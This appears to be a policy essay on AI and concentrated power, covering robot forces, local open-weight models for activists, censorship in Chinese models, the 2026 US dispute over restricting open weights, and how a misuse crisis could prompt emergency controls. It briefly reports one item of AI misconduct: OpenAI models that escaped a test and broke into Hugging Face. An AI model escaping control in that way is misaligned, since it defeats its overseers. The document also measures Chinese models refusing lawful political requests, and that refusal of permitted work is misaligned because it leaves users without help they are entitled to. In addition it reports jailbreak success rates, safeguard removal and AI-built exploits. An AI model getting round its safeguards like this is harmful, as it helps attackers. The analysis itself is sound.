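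Production is a stronger chokepoint for robots that could do a soldier's work on the ground, because nobody yet makes them in large numbers. But China's lead in humanoids would give its government much of the control over such robots, which would not restrain a Chinese leader. Other countries may also build their own factories, as the United States is trying to do with drones. Davidson and colleagues argue that governments should oversee any factory that could quickly switch to making autonomous weapons. By that standard, an AI company with a large robot factory would need oversight even if it had never sold anything to an army.

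### Scarcity favours the state

When military machines are scarce, governments are likely to get most of them. A government can place large orders, forbid private ownership and use the equipment its army already has. Limits on production therefore protect against a private group or a company executive building an army, but they increase a head of state's advantage over everyone else.

Letting citizens arm themselves would reduce that advantage, and Ukraine shows that this is possible. Tollast describes its drone supply as a fragmented mix of private companies, government bodies and non-governmental organisations. Armed citizens could make it harder for a usurper to hold a city. But the same drones would be useful to assassins and private militias, and they wouldn't free anyone who had already been arrested. Keeping enough human soldiers who might refuse an unlawful order looks like a safer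 way to restrain a head of state.

### Taking over machines that others built

Someone with enough hacking ability could take over existing machines instead of building or buying their own. Davidson and colleagues note that armed forces are already vulnerable to cyberattack, but say today's weapons aren't autonomous or widespread enough for hacking to produce a coup. That would change if robots replaced soldiers, especially if most of them ran the same software and so had the same flaws.

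In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a flaw that let an attacker within Bluetooth range take full control of several models of Unitree's commercial robots. A compromised robot could then hack others nearby. Military robots should have better protection, but an attack using a single flaw could still spread through a fleet that shared one design.

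Open models with strong hacking skills would let more people attempt such an attack, but they would also help defenders. If the robots themselves ran an open model, attackers could study a copy to find inputs that make it misbehave.

Using several suppliers offers only limited protection here. Suppose an army divides its robots equally among four unrelated systems, and an attacker takes over one of them. The attacker then has a quarter of the force, and Davidson estimated that a tenth might be enough if the rest did nothing. Programming robots to stop and wait during a constitutional crisis would therefore leave the attacker unopposed. Letting robots decide for themselves when to fight other robots would create a different danger.

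Off-switches create a similar problem, because an attacker who captured a shared switch could shut down the three-quarters of the force that was still loyal. Each system needs its own switch, and different people should control each one.

Human soldiers can resist a takeover without anyone having programmed them to, and no software flaw affects all of them at once. To preserve this safeguard, an army has to keep enough soldiers to defeat whatever part of its robot force an attacker might capture. Reserving domestic operations for people would give the army a reason to keep them. This rule would also be easier to enforce than one about a model's training, because the public could see robots patrolling the streets without inspecting their software.

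## Locally run models for dissidents, journalists and civil society

People who organise against a government need to keep their plans from it. If they run an open-weight model on their own computer, nobody else receives their prompts and files, whereas the company that runs a closed model receives all of them. But the models that fit on an ordinary computer are weaker than the best ones, and many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese developers, whose models often refuse to help with political activity in China.

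### What running a model locally protects

To run a model locally, a user downloads its weights and a free program that loads them, such as Ollama or LM Studio. *AI for Individual Rights*, a Human Rights Foundation (HRF) guide for activists, explains that prompts and files then stay on the device and that the model works without an internet connection. The user needs no account or credit card, and nobody can withdraw the model later. In April 2026 HRF reported that Russian officials had proposed laws that could block ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini unless their developers ran them on state-controlled infrastructure. If those services were blocked, Russians who had already downloaded a model could keep using it.

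How much privacy a user gains by running a model locally depends on the government. An American company that does business in India may hand over a user's prompts when an Indian court orders it to. It has much less reason to obey a court in Iran, where Anthropic, for example, doesn't offer its service. An Iranian activist probably has more to fear from a stolen password or spyware than from a court order.

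A local model doesn't protect against spyware, which can record the screen as the user types. Police who seize a laptop can read saved conversations if the disk isn't encrypted or if they force the owner to unlock it. The download may also attract attention. A compressed model with 27 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes, and an internet provider can see a transfer of that size and where it came from. A VPN hides the source, but the provider can often tell that the customer is using one. Users can avoid the download by copying the file from a friend's memory stick.

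Connecting a local model to other services can also expose the user's activity. An AI agent is most useful when it can read the user's email, open files and send messages. HRF recommends open-source agents such as OpenClaw and Hermes, but warns that "agents are not privacy tools" and tells activists not to give them sensitive files or passwords. If the user controls an agent through Telegram, Telegram may see the commands even though the model runs locally.

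### Gladstein's case for open weights

In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy, November 2026), Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, argues that activists need open-weight models. He imagines a dissident in Iran, India or Thailand who has one night to plan a protest. A closed model could help her, but the authorities might get her prompts by asking the company, or through a spy or rogue employee. Closed models also generally require a credit card from a trusted bank, which excludes billions of people. Gladstein concludes that open weights are the only way for her to use AI without leaking information. He makes the same argument for journalists with unpublished stories and for election monitors who need to keep their plans from the ruling party.

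A government can block a site like Hugging Face, so Gladstein goes too far when he says that nobody can stop people from downloading a model from such a site. He also reports that Nvidia has acquired Hugging Face, so Nvidia could now restrict downloads too.

Over the past year, the Human Rights Foundation has given AI assistants to dozens of activists, including Srdja Popovic from Serbia, Roya Mahboob from Afghanistan and Leopoldo López from Venezuela. Activists have built software by describing it to an AI agent. Their projects include online museums about political prisoners, apps for the families of jailed dissidents, tools for organising protests more securely, and ways to communicate when the internet goes down.

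These examples suggest that activists find AI useful, but not that they run it locally. HRF's *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders* (2026) describes the foundation's tool, which lets users choose between a closed model from a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI and a model on a server whose operator can't read the prompts. Neither runs on the activist's computer. Gladstein concedes that phone-sized models aren't powerful enough for the agents activists need, and that local AI is still at an early stage.

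The examples also don't measure how much difference AI made. HRF says that work which used to cost activists $10,000 or $100,000 can now cost $10 or $100, but doesn't explain how it arrived at those figures. HRF trains the activists and helped develop the tool, so it has reason to be enthusiastic. A better test would compare what similar groups achieved with and without AI, and with local versus hosted models.

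In August 2026 five organisations launched a cooperative that will provide local AI equipment and distributed backups of evidence, according to HRDAG's *Human Rights Organizations Launch Technology Freedom Cooperative to Protect Critical Data* (2026). The five include HRDAG, which analyses data on human rights violations, and the Invisible Institute, a journalism organisation in Chicago. The announcement describes only plans. Shared equipment could run larger models than a laptop can, but it would also give the police a single place to raid.

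These groups value independence from large companies as well as secrecy. Giandana Gigena's *Openness in AI development* (2026), written for the digital rights organisation Access Now, similarly presents openness as a way to give people more control over AI in the long term.

### What fits on a laptop

A computer's memory largely determines which models it can run at a useful speed:

| Equipment | What it can run | How far it trails the best released closed models |
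|---|---|---|
| Phone | Models with a few billion parameters | Too far for useful agents, in Gladstein's view |
| Laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory | Compressed models with about 30 billion parameters, slowly | About the same as a workstation running the same model |
| Workstation with one gaming graphics card | The same models, faster | 6 to 12 months in August 2025 |
| Rented server with many chips | The largest open models, such as Kimi K3 | About 4 months in early 2026, and 6 to 7 months for hacking in October |

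The workstation figure comes from Epoch AI, which looked at models that fit on a graphics card costing under $2,500. For example, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from July 2025 scored 53 on a combined index of abilities, while OpenAI's o1, released almost eight months earlier, scored 52. Epoch AI cautions that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests, so the real lag may be longer.

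In April, the AI testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Qwen3.5 27B and Google's Gemma 4 31B matched GPT-5, then eight months old, at its low and medium settings. On an index of agent tasks, Qwen3.5 scored 55 and GPT-5 at its medium setting scored 46. But on a test of factual knowledge that penalises invented answers, the two small models scored −42 and −45, while GPT-5 scored −10. Users of small models are therefore better off supplying the text of a law or a leaked contract than relying on what the model learned in training.

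Small models are still improving. In August Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a single chip. Artificial Analysis found that it roughly matched Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters. According to Hugging Face (2026), Muse Glimmer is intended for private uses such as document analysis and personal assistants.

People can also run a much larger model if they are willing to wait. Ferreira (2026), in *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model*, describes an experimental program that runs a 1.5-terabyte model on a computer with only 25 gigabytes of memory. The program is slow, so it would be better suited to writing a short report overnight than to holding a conversation.

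### Private use of larger models

A rented server can run a stronger model than a laptop, but the user again depends on a company that takes payment and might be able to read the data. Some hosted services keep the operator from reading prompts and answers by processing them in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the server. The HRF guide recommends two encrypted services, Maple AI and Tinfoil, and Maple lets people open anonymous accounts if they pay in bitcoin.

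In December 2025, HRF reported that services of this kind worked only with open models. A closed developer that offered the same privacy would have to stop reading prompts to catch abuse. Open weights may therefore make private access possible even for activists who don't run a model themselves, which supports Gladstein's broader claim.

Encrypted services still have weaknesses that a local model doesn't. The user needs an internet connection, a government can block the service, and the company that runs it can shut it down. The user also has to trust that the protected hardware has no flaw.

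An activist who needs the best closed model can use a proxy that mixes prompts from many people before sending them to the developer. This makes it hard for the developer to tell who wrote a prompt, but the developer can still read it, so a prompt that lists the members of a protest group exposes them no matter who sends it.

### Censorship in Chinese models

Chinese models lead Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*, with Nanbeige4.3-33B just ahead of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B. An activist who wants the strongest local model is therefore likely to choose a Chinese one.

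Liu, Yu and colleagues tested how such models treat lawful, non-violent political activity in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026). They wrote 72 requests and set each one in China, in a foreign democracy and in an invented place, changing only the city names and the word for the government. In English, four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests about China, 24% of those about foreign democracies and 29% of those about invented places. Kimi, for instance, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but refused the same request set in China and pointed the user to official channels.

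Across all settings, the Chinese models refused 60% of requests to mobilise people and 33% of requests that only expressed a view. They even refused 54% of requests to organise support for the government. They also refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone, so they could refuse to help someone write an opinion article too.

Censorship can be harder to notice in Chinese, where 23% of the answers to political requests avoided the task without openly refusing it, compared with 2% in English. American models weren't neutral either. They refused 23% of the requests about China and none of those about foreign democracies.

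An activist with a local copy might meet fewer refusals than Liu and colleagues did. They couldn't separate refusals trained into the weights from those caused by filters on the developers' services, and a downloaded model doesn't include those filters. But some of the censorship does seem to be in the weights. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research by Naseh and others, who compared hosted and local versions of Chinese models. They found that DeepSeek's R1 censored political questions in several languages and that models distilled from it did the same. Just Security warns that a locally hosted Chinese model may deny the Tiananmen Square massacre.

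A more recent test of distillation had the opposite result. The American company CTGT trained a new model on the answers of DeepSeek V4 Flash, then tested both models on 152 pairs of questions, each with one question about China. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that the censorship didn't carry over. The DeepSeek model answered a question about detention camps for Uyghurs by denying that there was any evidence of them, while the new model answered that the evidence showed they existed. CTGT designed its model for financial work, so the training material may have contained little political censorship to copy. The company tested only these two models and doesn't know why the censorship disappeared.

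The slant also varies by language. When CAISI tested Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, its answers matched about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. The slant is therefore a bigger concern for Chinese activists, who are the most likely to need help in Chinese, than for Venezuelan ones.

Censorship can also interfere with document analysis. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), eight models from Chinese providers refused 18 of 23,736 attempts at purely financial questions. Fifteen of those refusals came from three DeepSeek models, which all rejected the same five questions about the drinks company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. The models ran on hosted services, so a local copy might have answered. The overall refusal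 rate is tiny, but a journalist investigating Chinese officials would encounter names like Xi's far more often than a financial analyst would.

Users can avoid much of this by choosing a model from another country, such as Muse Glimmer, which is only slightly weaker than Qwen3.6 27B in Artificial Analysis' August comparison. They can also retrain a Chinese model to answer political questions, using the same methods that others use to stop it refusing to help with crime.

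### Whether governments gain more

Security agencies can run the same open models on more machines and with more data. HRF reports that 11 African countries have spent more than $2 billion on Chinese-built surveillance systems, and that Russia is spending $29 million on AI censorship. The Russian sum would buy more than 11,000 of the graphics cards that Epoch AI considered.

HRF replies that an AI assistant adds a great deal to what a small dissident group can do but little to a government's abilities, because dictators already have public relations firms, design agencies and investigators, and dissident groups usually have none. This argument is convincing for work that the government could already pay for, but much less so for surveillance, because a shortage of staff used to limit how many people the police could watch. Mali's intelligence service got a nationwide surveillance platform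 with the help of a single consultant.

Activists gain most when a modest model can adequately do work they couldn't previously pay for. Translation is a good example, because a ministry already employs translators, while a small group may have nobody who can put testimony into English for a foreign court. A local model can translate the testimony without revealing a witness's name to anyone outside the group, though someone who knows both languages should check the important passages.

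Document analysis also suits local models, because the facts are in the files and the user can check each answer against the source page. If a journalist's laptop reads 200 tokens a second, it can get through 10,000 leaked pages of about 500 tokens each in about seven hours. Even if the police have millions more files, the journalist can still find evidence of a bribe in the leaked ones.

Secure software could help activists even more, but mistakes in it are more dangerous. An app for prisoners' families may hold the list of names the police want, and a person who can't program may not notice that an AI agent has left it unprotected. A programmer should review such an app before anyone enters a real name.

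Some uses of AI would create a new target for the authorities. HRF suggests that a 20-person pro-democracy organisation in Turkey could feed its meeting transcripts, weekly updates and messages into one system that drafts its reports. That could save days of work, but a single raid or break-in could then give the authorities a searchable record of the whole organisation.

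## Whether restricting open-weight release concentrates power

Activists and small companies can run strong models themselves only while developers are allowed to publish weights and users are allowed to run them. In July 2026, the US government considered limiting Chinese open-weight models. Critics replied that limits would give more power to a few American AI companies and to the officials who write the rules.

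### How a restriction could concentrate power

Restricting open-weight release can weaken a small firm's bargaining power with sellers of paid models by removing a free model it could switch to. The firm loses most when the free model is nearly as good as the paid one.

Rules also cost money to follow, and much of that cost doesn't depend on the developer's size. Suppose it costs $5 million to test a model and document the results. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's revenue had reached a rate of $65 billion a year. At that rate, Anthropic would spend less than 0.01% of its annual revenue on the testing and documentation, while a developer with annual revenue of $50 million would spend 10%.

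Restricting open-weight release also gives officials power. In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) describes the dispute as more about who may build, copy and distribute AI than about what it can do. An official who approves releases can delay a critic's model or speed up an ally's. This could concentrate political power even in a market with many suppliers, because they would all need the same permission.

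### How few suppliers businesses already use

The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) cites an estimate by Menlo Ventures that three providers account for about 88% of US enterprises' use of AI through programming interfaces. Menlo is a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. The article's author uses the figure to argue for more open-weight models and works for Reflection, an American company that develops them.

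Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of the market and adding up the results. If three companies split 88% of a market equally, their squared shares would total about 2,580, and an unequal split would give more. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

Menlo's figure probably misses most models that companies run on machines they control, which is how many businesses use open weights. SamSearch, in an article for government contractors, reports that Chinese models accounted for 46% of US developers' use on platforms such as OpenRouter, up from 4.5% in early 2025. Those platforms attract people who like to compare and switch models, so 46% is probably too high for American business as a whole. As with downloads, wide use of open models doesn't necessarily bring their developers much revenue.

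### The dispute after Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. Four days later, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that parts of the administration were reviving curbs that other officials had blocked in 2025. The Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese developers on its Entity List, which restricts what American firms may supply to listed organisations. The White House had considered letting US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition.

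The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises a New York Times investigation, which reported that US officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on US cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers of open models. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, while executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that the two would lock in their market position. The newspaper, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, relied on current and former officials in government and industry.

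Opponents of restrictions published their letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), on 24 July with 25 signatories. Microsoft reported more than 270 on 3 August. The signatories argue that open weights create competition in chips, cloud services and applications as well as in models, and keep customers from being locked into one provider, while relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They accept that developers can't control weights after release, but want policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and give startups and researchers more access to compute. The letter doesn't mention China.

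Most of the well-known signatories have something to gain. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend less on Nvidia's chips, so people who run open models could become Nvidia's main customers. Replit builds its products on other companies' models, and open models lower its costs. OpenAI sells mostly closed models, but Forlini suggests it fears that officials will decide which models companies may offer. OpenAI already had to work closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

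Anthropic didn't sign, and in his reply of 27 July, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping criminals or hostile armies. He mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States has, whether or not it publishes them. He asked for tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

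Anthropic also has money at stake. It sells access to closed models and was preparing to list its shares. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that successful open models could reduce its profit margins. In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) accuses the company of opposing a ban while trying to outlaw everything that makes open models good.

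That charge is exaggerated, because Anthropic's proposals would leave existing models alone and allow new ones that passed the tests. But Amodei says that distillation brings Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, and that they can't overtake it without American chips. If his measures worked, open models would fall further behind, and the heads of leading American companies would have exclusive access to the most capable models for longer. Someone who is more afraid of the Chinese government than of those executives could reasonably accept that result.

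The reported lobbying and Anthropic's denial are compatible, because a company can press for sanctions on Chinese developers without wanting to ban open weights in general.

### What replaced "monitor, don't restrict"

In 2024 NTIA recommended that the US government monitor open-weight models for risks but not restrict them. The administration's current approach follows part of that advice. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) describes a framework that lets companies voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release. The framework states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. It leaves the treatment of Chinese models to separate negotiations.

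The White House doesn't plan to publish the framework. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) links to a report that the government withheld a seven-page version, dated 31 July, from a group that had sued for it. The public therefore can't check what officials ask of each company in return for the government's goodwill. Even a voluntary scheme can give officials a lot of power if companies are afraid to stay out of it.

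### The House chairs' report

On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. They fear a different kind of concentration, in which American businesses come to depend on developers who answer to the Chinese government. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares open weights with Huawei's telecom equipment, as Sharma does, and warns that models are harder to trace than the equipment because people can adapt and rename them.

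The investigation covered three companies. Airbnb runs versions of Alibaba's Qwen on infrastructure in the United States, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day. Anysphere built the main model in its coding tool Cursor on a Moonshot model, a fact the public learned only after an outside developer identified the Moonshot model. DoorDash had made substantial use of 25 Chinese model families, defining substantial use as at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer.

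DoorDash's evidence weakens the comparison with Huawei. The company said that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately. Companies that can switch so easily aren't yet very dependent on Chinese suppliers and would find it easier to comply with a ban.

The chairs' security argument has more support. They cite an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. Removing most of the Zhipu model's safeguards cost an estimated $4,400. But attackers could still get the model even if American delivery companies were kept from using it.

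The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) examined whether American firms had to choose between expensive closed models and cheap Chinese ones. Many currently face that choice. The best American open model came tenth in the ranking the committees used, behind six Chinese ones. The committee chairs' 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal systems, contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. The chairs also want the government to support American open-weight models. They don't sell AI, but they consulted frontier developers that compete with the Chinese models.

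### Four kinds of restriction

The effect of restrictions on open-weight release on competition depends heavily on what the law forbids, but people on both sides talk about restrictions as if they were all alike.

| Restriction | Who can still comply | Who gains | Does it bind foreign developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on release | Developers that can live on selling a closed service | Closed developers, and open developers abroad | No |
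| Ban on use by domestic firms | Firms that can afford to switch | American developers, especially closed ones | No, but they lose American customers |
| Mandatory testing above a capability threshold | Developers that can pay for the tests and pass them | Closed developers, if the tests count safeguards that open models can't keep | Only if they want lawful American customers or their own government joins |
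| Limits on government purchasing | Suppliers that know which models they use | American developers that sell to the government | No, but they lose public customers |

### Bans on release

An American ban on publishing weights would stop Amazon and Reflection but not Moonshot or Mistral. It would remove American developers from the open-model market without much reducing the supply of strong open models, because most of these are Chinese and users could still download foreign models. Masnick argues that developers would then build the next generation of software on foreign tools.

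The outcome would be very different if China also stopped its developers from publishing open weights, as its draft export controls might. Uren (2026) wrote in July in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that both governments had signalled plans to restrict open weights. If both banned releases, the best new open model might come from a company such as Mistral, and closed developers could keep their lead for much longer. Of the four restrictions, a ban by both countries would do the most both to limit misuse of future models and to create exclusive access.

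None of the main parties to the 2026 dispute publicly asked for a general ban on release.

### Bans on use by domestic firms

The US government already has legal means to ban the use of Chinese models. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* describes a Commerce Department programme that could bar American firms from hosting them. The department used it to prohibit the products of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, in 2024 and a category of Chinese technology for connected cars in January 2025. It could similarly prohibit models from individual developers or every Chinese model of a certain kind.

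A ban would not erase existing copies, but it could still change the market. Cloud companies are few and visible, so they would probably obey, and a startup that rents chips from them would lose access to the model. The people who most need a cheap model are also the least likely to own the hardware to run it. A company with its own servers, however, could keep running a copy that inspectors would struggle to find.

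The proposal to make hosts liable for breaches would also favour large companies. Microsoft could pay for its own security tests and survive a lawsuit, while a small hosting company might stop offering Chinese models. Customers would still have access to them, but from fewer suppliers.

Adding a developer to the Entity List may limit American use of its models less than either side expects. The list mainly restricts what Americans send to a company, not what they download from it. Axios reports that a listing would effectively bar Americans from using a developer's models without a licence, but Zhipu is already listed, and Just Security reports that the American coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf have integrated its models. To stop such use, officials would probably need a further rule or enough pressure to frighten customers away.

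One of Axios' sources described a slower approach that combines purchasing rules, threats of listing and public campaigns against companies that use Chinese models. Such pressure may be enough by itself. A large firm has lawyers who can judge how serious a threat is, but a small one may give in.

Brookings compares a ban on Chinese models with the steep US tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says have raised prices. The comparison supports the prediction that a ban would raise costs. It is weaker evidence about how many suppliers would remain, because a new carmaker needs factories, while a software company can move many tasks to another model in a day.

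### Mandatory testing

Sacks calls Amodei's approach regulatory capture, the use of regulation by a company to shut out competitors. He argues that Anthropic spreads fear of AI to win rules that only Anthropic can easily meet. Kahn reports that Sacks predicts a "DMV for AI", named after the offices that license American drivers, would leave models in long queues and put American developers behind Chinese ones that don't face the same rules.

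Kahn argues that regulation doesn't have to destroy competition. He points to San Francisco, which has more than 3,000 restaurants even though each has to follow food safety and labour rules. He concedes that large chains find compliance easier. The comparison understates the risk that AI regulation poses to competition, because only a handful of companies publish models near the frontier, and losing two of them would matter far more than losing two restaurants.

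Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors. Many of the laws it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low training costs, or apply only to the most capable models. A revenue threshold would exempt a small company with an excellent model, but the July proposal uses a capability threshold, which would not. It would exempt the weaker models that startups and universities produce, but not the more capable ones that limit a leading company's exclusive access.

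Open-weight developers could find a safety test harder to pass than to pay for, because they can't cite filters, monitoring or account bans as closed developers can. If the law required a model to stay safe after users had modified it, probably no open model with dangerous abilities would pass. The rule would apply equally to all developers but would in practice ban the strongest open-weight releases.

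A test could instead measure how much a release adds to what people can already get, as the World Economic Forum article recommends. An open model only slightly better than existing ones might then pass. This approach would protect competition better, but it would let the least careful developer set the standard, since each dangerous release would make the next one look less harmful.

What the tests cover matters just as much. Just Security's proposal would test for hidden backdoors, vulnerability to hijacking, and ideological alignment with a foreign adversary, and it predicts that no current Chinese model would come close to passing. Testing for backdoors protects users whoever made the model, but testing for ideology would give officials influence over what models say about politics, and a later administration could change which views count as the adversary's.

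Testing need not take long. A Just Security author who worked on AI diplomacy at the State Department saw CAISI test DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the Commerce Department then held the results for months. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 within days of its launch. These tests were limited, but the R1 case suggests that indecisive officials could cause longer delays than the technical work.

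Even short testing delays can add up. Suppose an open developer needs five months to match a closed model after it goes on sale, and each model spends two months in testing before release. The closed developer has sole use of its model for the first two months, and the public gets an equivalent open model nine months after the closed one was finished. Without testing, the wait would be five months. Restricting the closed developer's internal use of its model during testing would reduce its advantage.

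Public funding for testing would remove much of the advantage large developers have over small ones. Just Security estimates that $60 million a year would pay for regular government testing. If CAISI tested 30 models a year, small developers would be spared a cost of $2 million per model. They would still need staff to answer questions and fix problems.

Who runs the tests also matters. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* describes a proposal by Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, for an industry body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. A bill would instead have CAISI manage a network of approved auditors. An industry body might understand the technology better, but the largest companies could be judging their competitors' models. A government agency avoids that conflict of interest but gives the president more influence.

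The article also proposes that foreign and American models alike should have to pass the tests to enter the US market. For a foreign open model that failed, this would amount to a ban on use, which would face the same difficulty with existing copies. Amodei accepts that testing has to be global to work and that China would have to take part.

### Limits on government purchasing

Government purchasing rules leave the rest of the market free to use any model. They are also easier to justify, since a government has good reason to know what software handles its records. The No Adversarial AI Act, an early version of such a rule from June 2025, would stop federal agencies from buying or using models from companies tied to the Chinese Communist Party or other foreign adversaries, with limited exceptions, according to MeriTalk.

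The effect depends on how much of a supplier's business the rule covers. Bot Mutiny describes the House chairs' proposal as covering federal systems and contract work, with a narrow route to a waiver. In a letter obtained by Semafor, Senator Tom Cotton went further and asked for a ban on use by government contractors. Under a rule limited to contract work, a cloud company could use Qwen for its commercial customers and another model for the Pentagon, but a ban on use by contractors would force it to give up Qwen everywhere or stop selling to the government.

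Even the narrow version creates paperwork, because the House chairs want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. A company such as DoorDash, with dozens of models from many sources, would have to trace each one. A large contractor can hire people to do this, but a small one may buy a closed model from a well-known supplier because it is easier to document.

Purchasing rules can also spread. Just Security cites security guidance from the US standards agency that began as advice and is now a condition of defence contracts. Banks and insurers might copy a federal list of approved models even if no law requires them to.

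The government could use the same purchasing power to increase competition by buying from several American open-weight developers, including new ones, and publishing the models it paid for. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. But if the government gave most of the money to one company, it would replace dependence on several Chinese developers with dependence on one American developer. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic showed that officials can also use purchasing rules to punish a supplier that won't accept their terms.

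### What would show that a restriction had raised concentration

The US government had not imposed a general restriction on Chinese open models when the House chairs published their report, so nobody can yet measure the effect of one. If it does impose one, simply comparing the market before and after would be misleading, because chip shortages, Chinese export licences and companies' own decisions to stop publishing could all make open models scarcer at the same time.

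A better test would compare companies that the rule covers with similar companies that it doesn't, such as federal contractors with other American firms, or American firms with European ones. Researchers would look at how many suppliers each group used, what it paid for a given quality of work, and how far the best open model available to it trailed the frontier. They would have to count models that companies run themselves. Otherwise a firm that moved from its own copy of Qwen to a paid Claude account would look like a new AI user, when it had actually become dependent on a supplier.

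Prices need the same care because they are falling anyway. Suppose the cost of a task falls from $40 to $1 in Europe over a year, but only to $4 in the United States after a ban. American firms would be paying a tenth of what they used to, but four times as much as their European competitors. That gap would suggest that the ban had kept American prices higher, if no other changes had affected the two places differently.

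A ban on Chinese models might instead create enough demand for American open models to bring new developers into the market. If the largest suppliers' combined share then fell, and small firms paid no more than before, the critics would have been wrong about that restriction.

To tell whether officials had gained too much power, researchers would need a record of every application, with the test results, the time taken and the reason for the decision. Market shares wouldn't show this. If companies that had criticised the president waited 90 days and his supporters waited 20, with similar models and test results, that would be strong evidence of abuse. Nobody outside the government can make that comparison while the terms of the reviews stay secret.

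## How a misuse crisis could lead to emergency control of AI

Opponents of the restrictions proposed in 2026 had months to organise against them, but might have only days after a serious attack. Suppose a small group uses an open-weight model to kill people or shut down essential services, and the public demands action. The developer can't recall the weights, so the government takes emergency powers over what it can still control: hosting companies, chips, networks and people. If officials keep those powers after the danger has passed, the head of state will have lasting control over AI.

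No open-weight model had set off such a crisis by early December 2026, but there is some evidence about each step.

### From an attack to a demand for action

Open models can already do part of an attacker's work, as GLM-5.3's $1,000 attacks on Firefox showed. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) also reports that the whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, and that spending about as much on Chrome produced no working attack. The paper takes no position on whether open models will help attackers more than defenders.

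The model's own safeguards are unlikely to prevent such attacks. GLM-5.3 never refused during these experiments, which the researchers described to it as a security exercise. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests but failed against Claude. Anthropic sells a competing model, but Epoch AI's experience also suggests that GLM-5.3's safeguards are weak.

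Emergency controls would probably follow only a much more serious incident than those so far, such as one that caused a long power cut or many deaths. Stealing files through a browser wouldn't cause a national emergency, and neither did the worse incidents that Aspen Digital, a policy programme, lists for 2026. In July the security company Sysdig reported what may be the first ransomware attack that an AI agent carried out from start to finish. The same month, OpenAI's own models, which had escaped from a test, broke into Hugging Face.

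It may also be hard to prove that an open model was responsible. No provider logs what people ask a downloaded copy, so investigators would need the attacker's own computer. A government that wanted new powers could blame an open model, and outsiders would struggle to check the claim.

The evidence about public opinion is the weakest. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, warns that one major misuse could turn the public against open models and end openness altogether, but it cites no polling. People might instead blame the company that left its systems unpatched. Still, legislators can act quickly after a shock. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which widened government surveillance powers, within seven weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks, and only one senator voted against it.

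### Why published weights push governments towards surveillance

If attackers used a closed model, the government could order the developer to switch it off. With an open model, officials would have to find the copies or stop people from running them.

| What the government can control | What it could do quickly | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Order download sites and cloud companies to drop the model | Foreign hosts and copies on private machines |
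| Chips | Make data centres check who rents them | Chips that people already own |
| Networks | Block foreign sites and look for very large downloads | Existing copies, and files people pass on by hand |
| People | Search homes, question known users and monitor computers | Anyone the authorities don't suspect |

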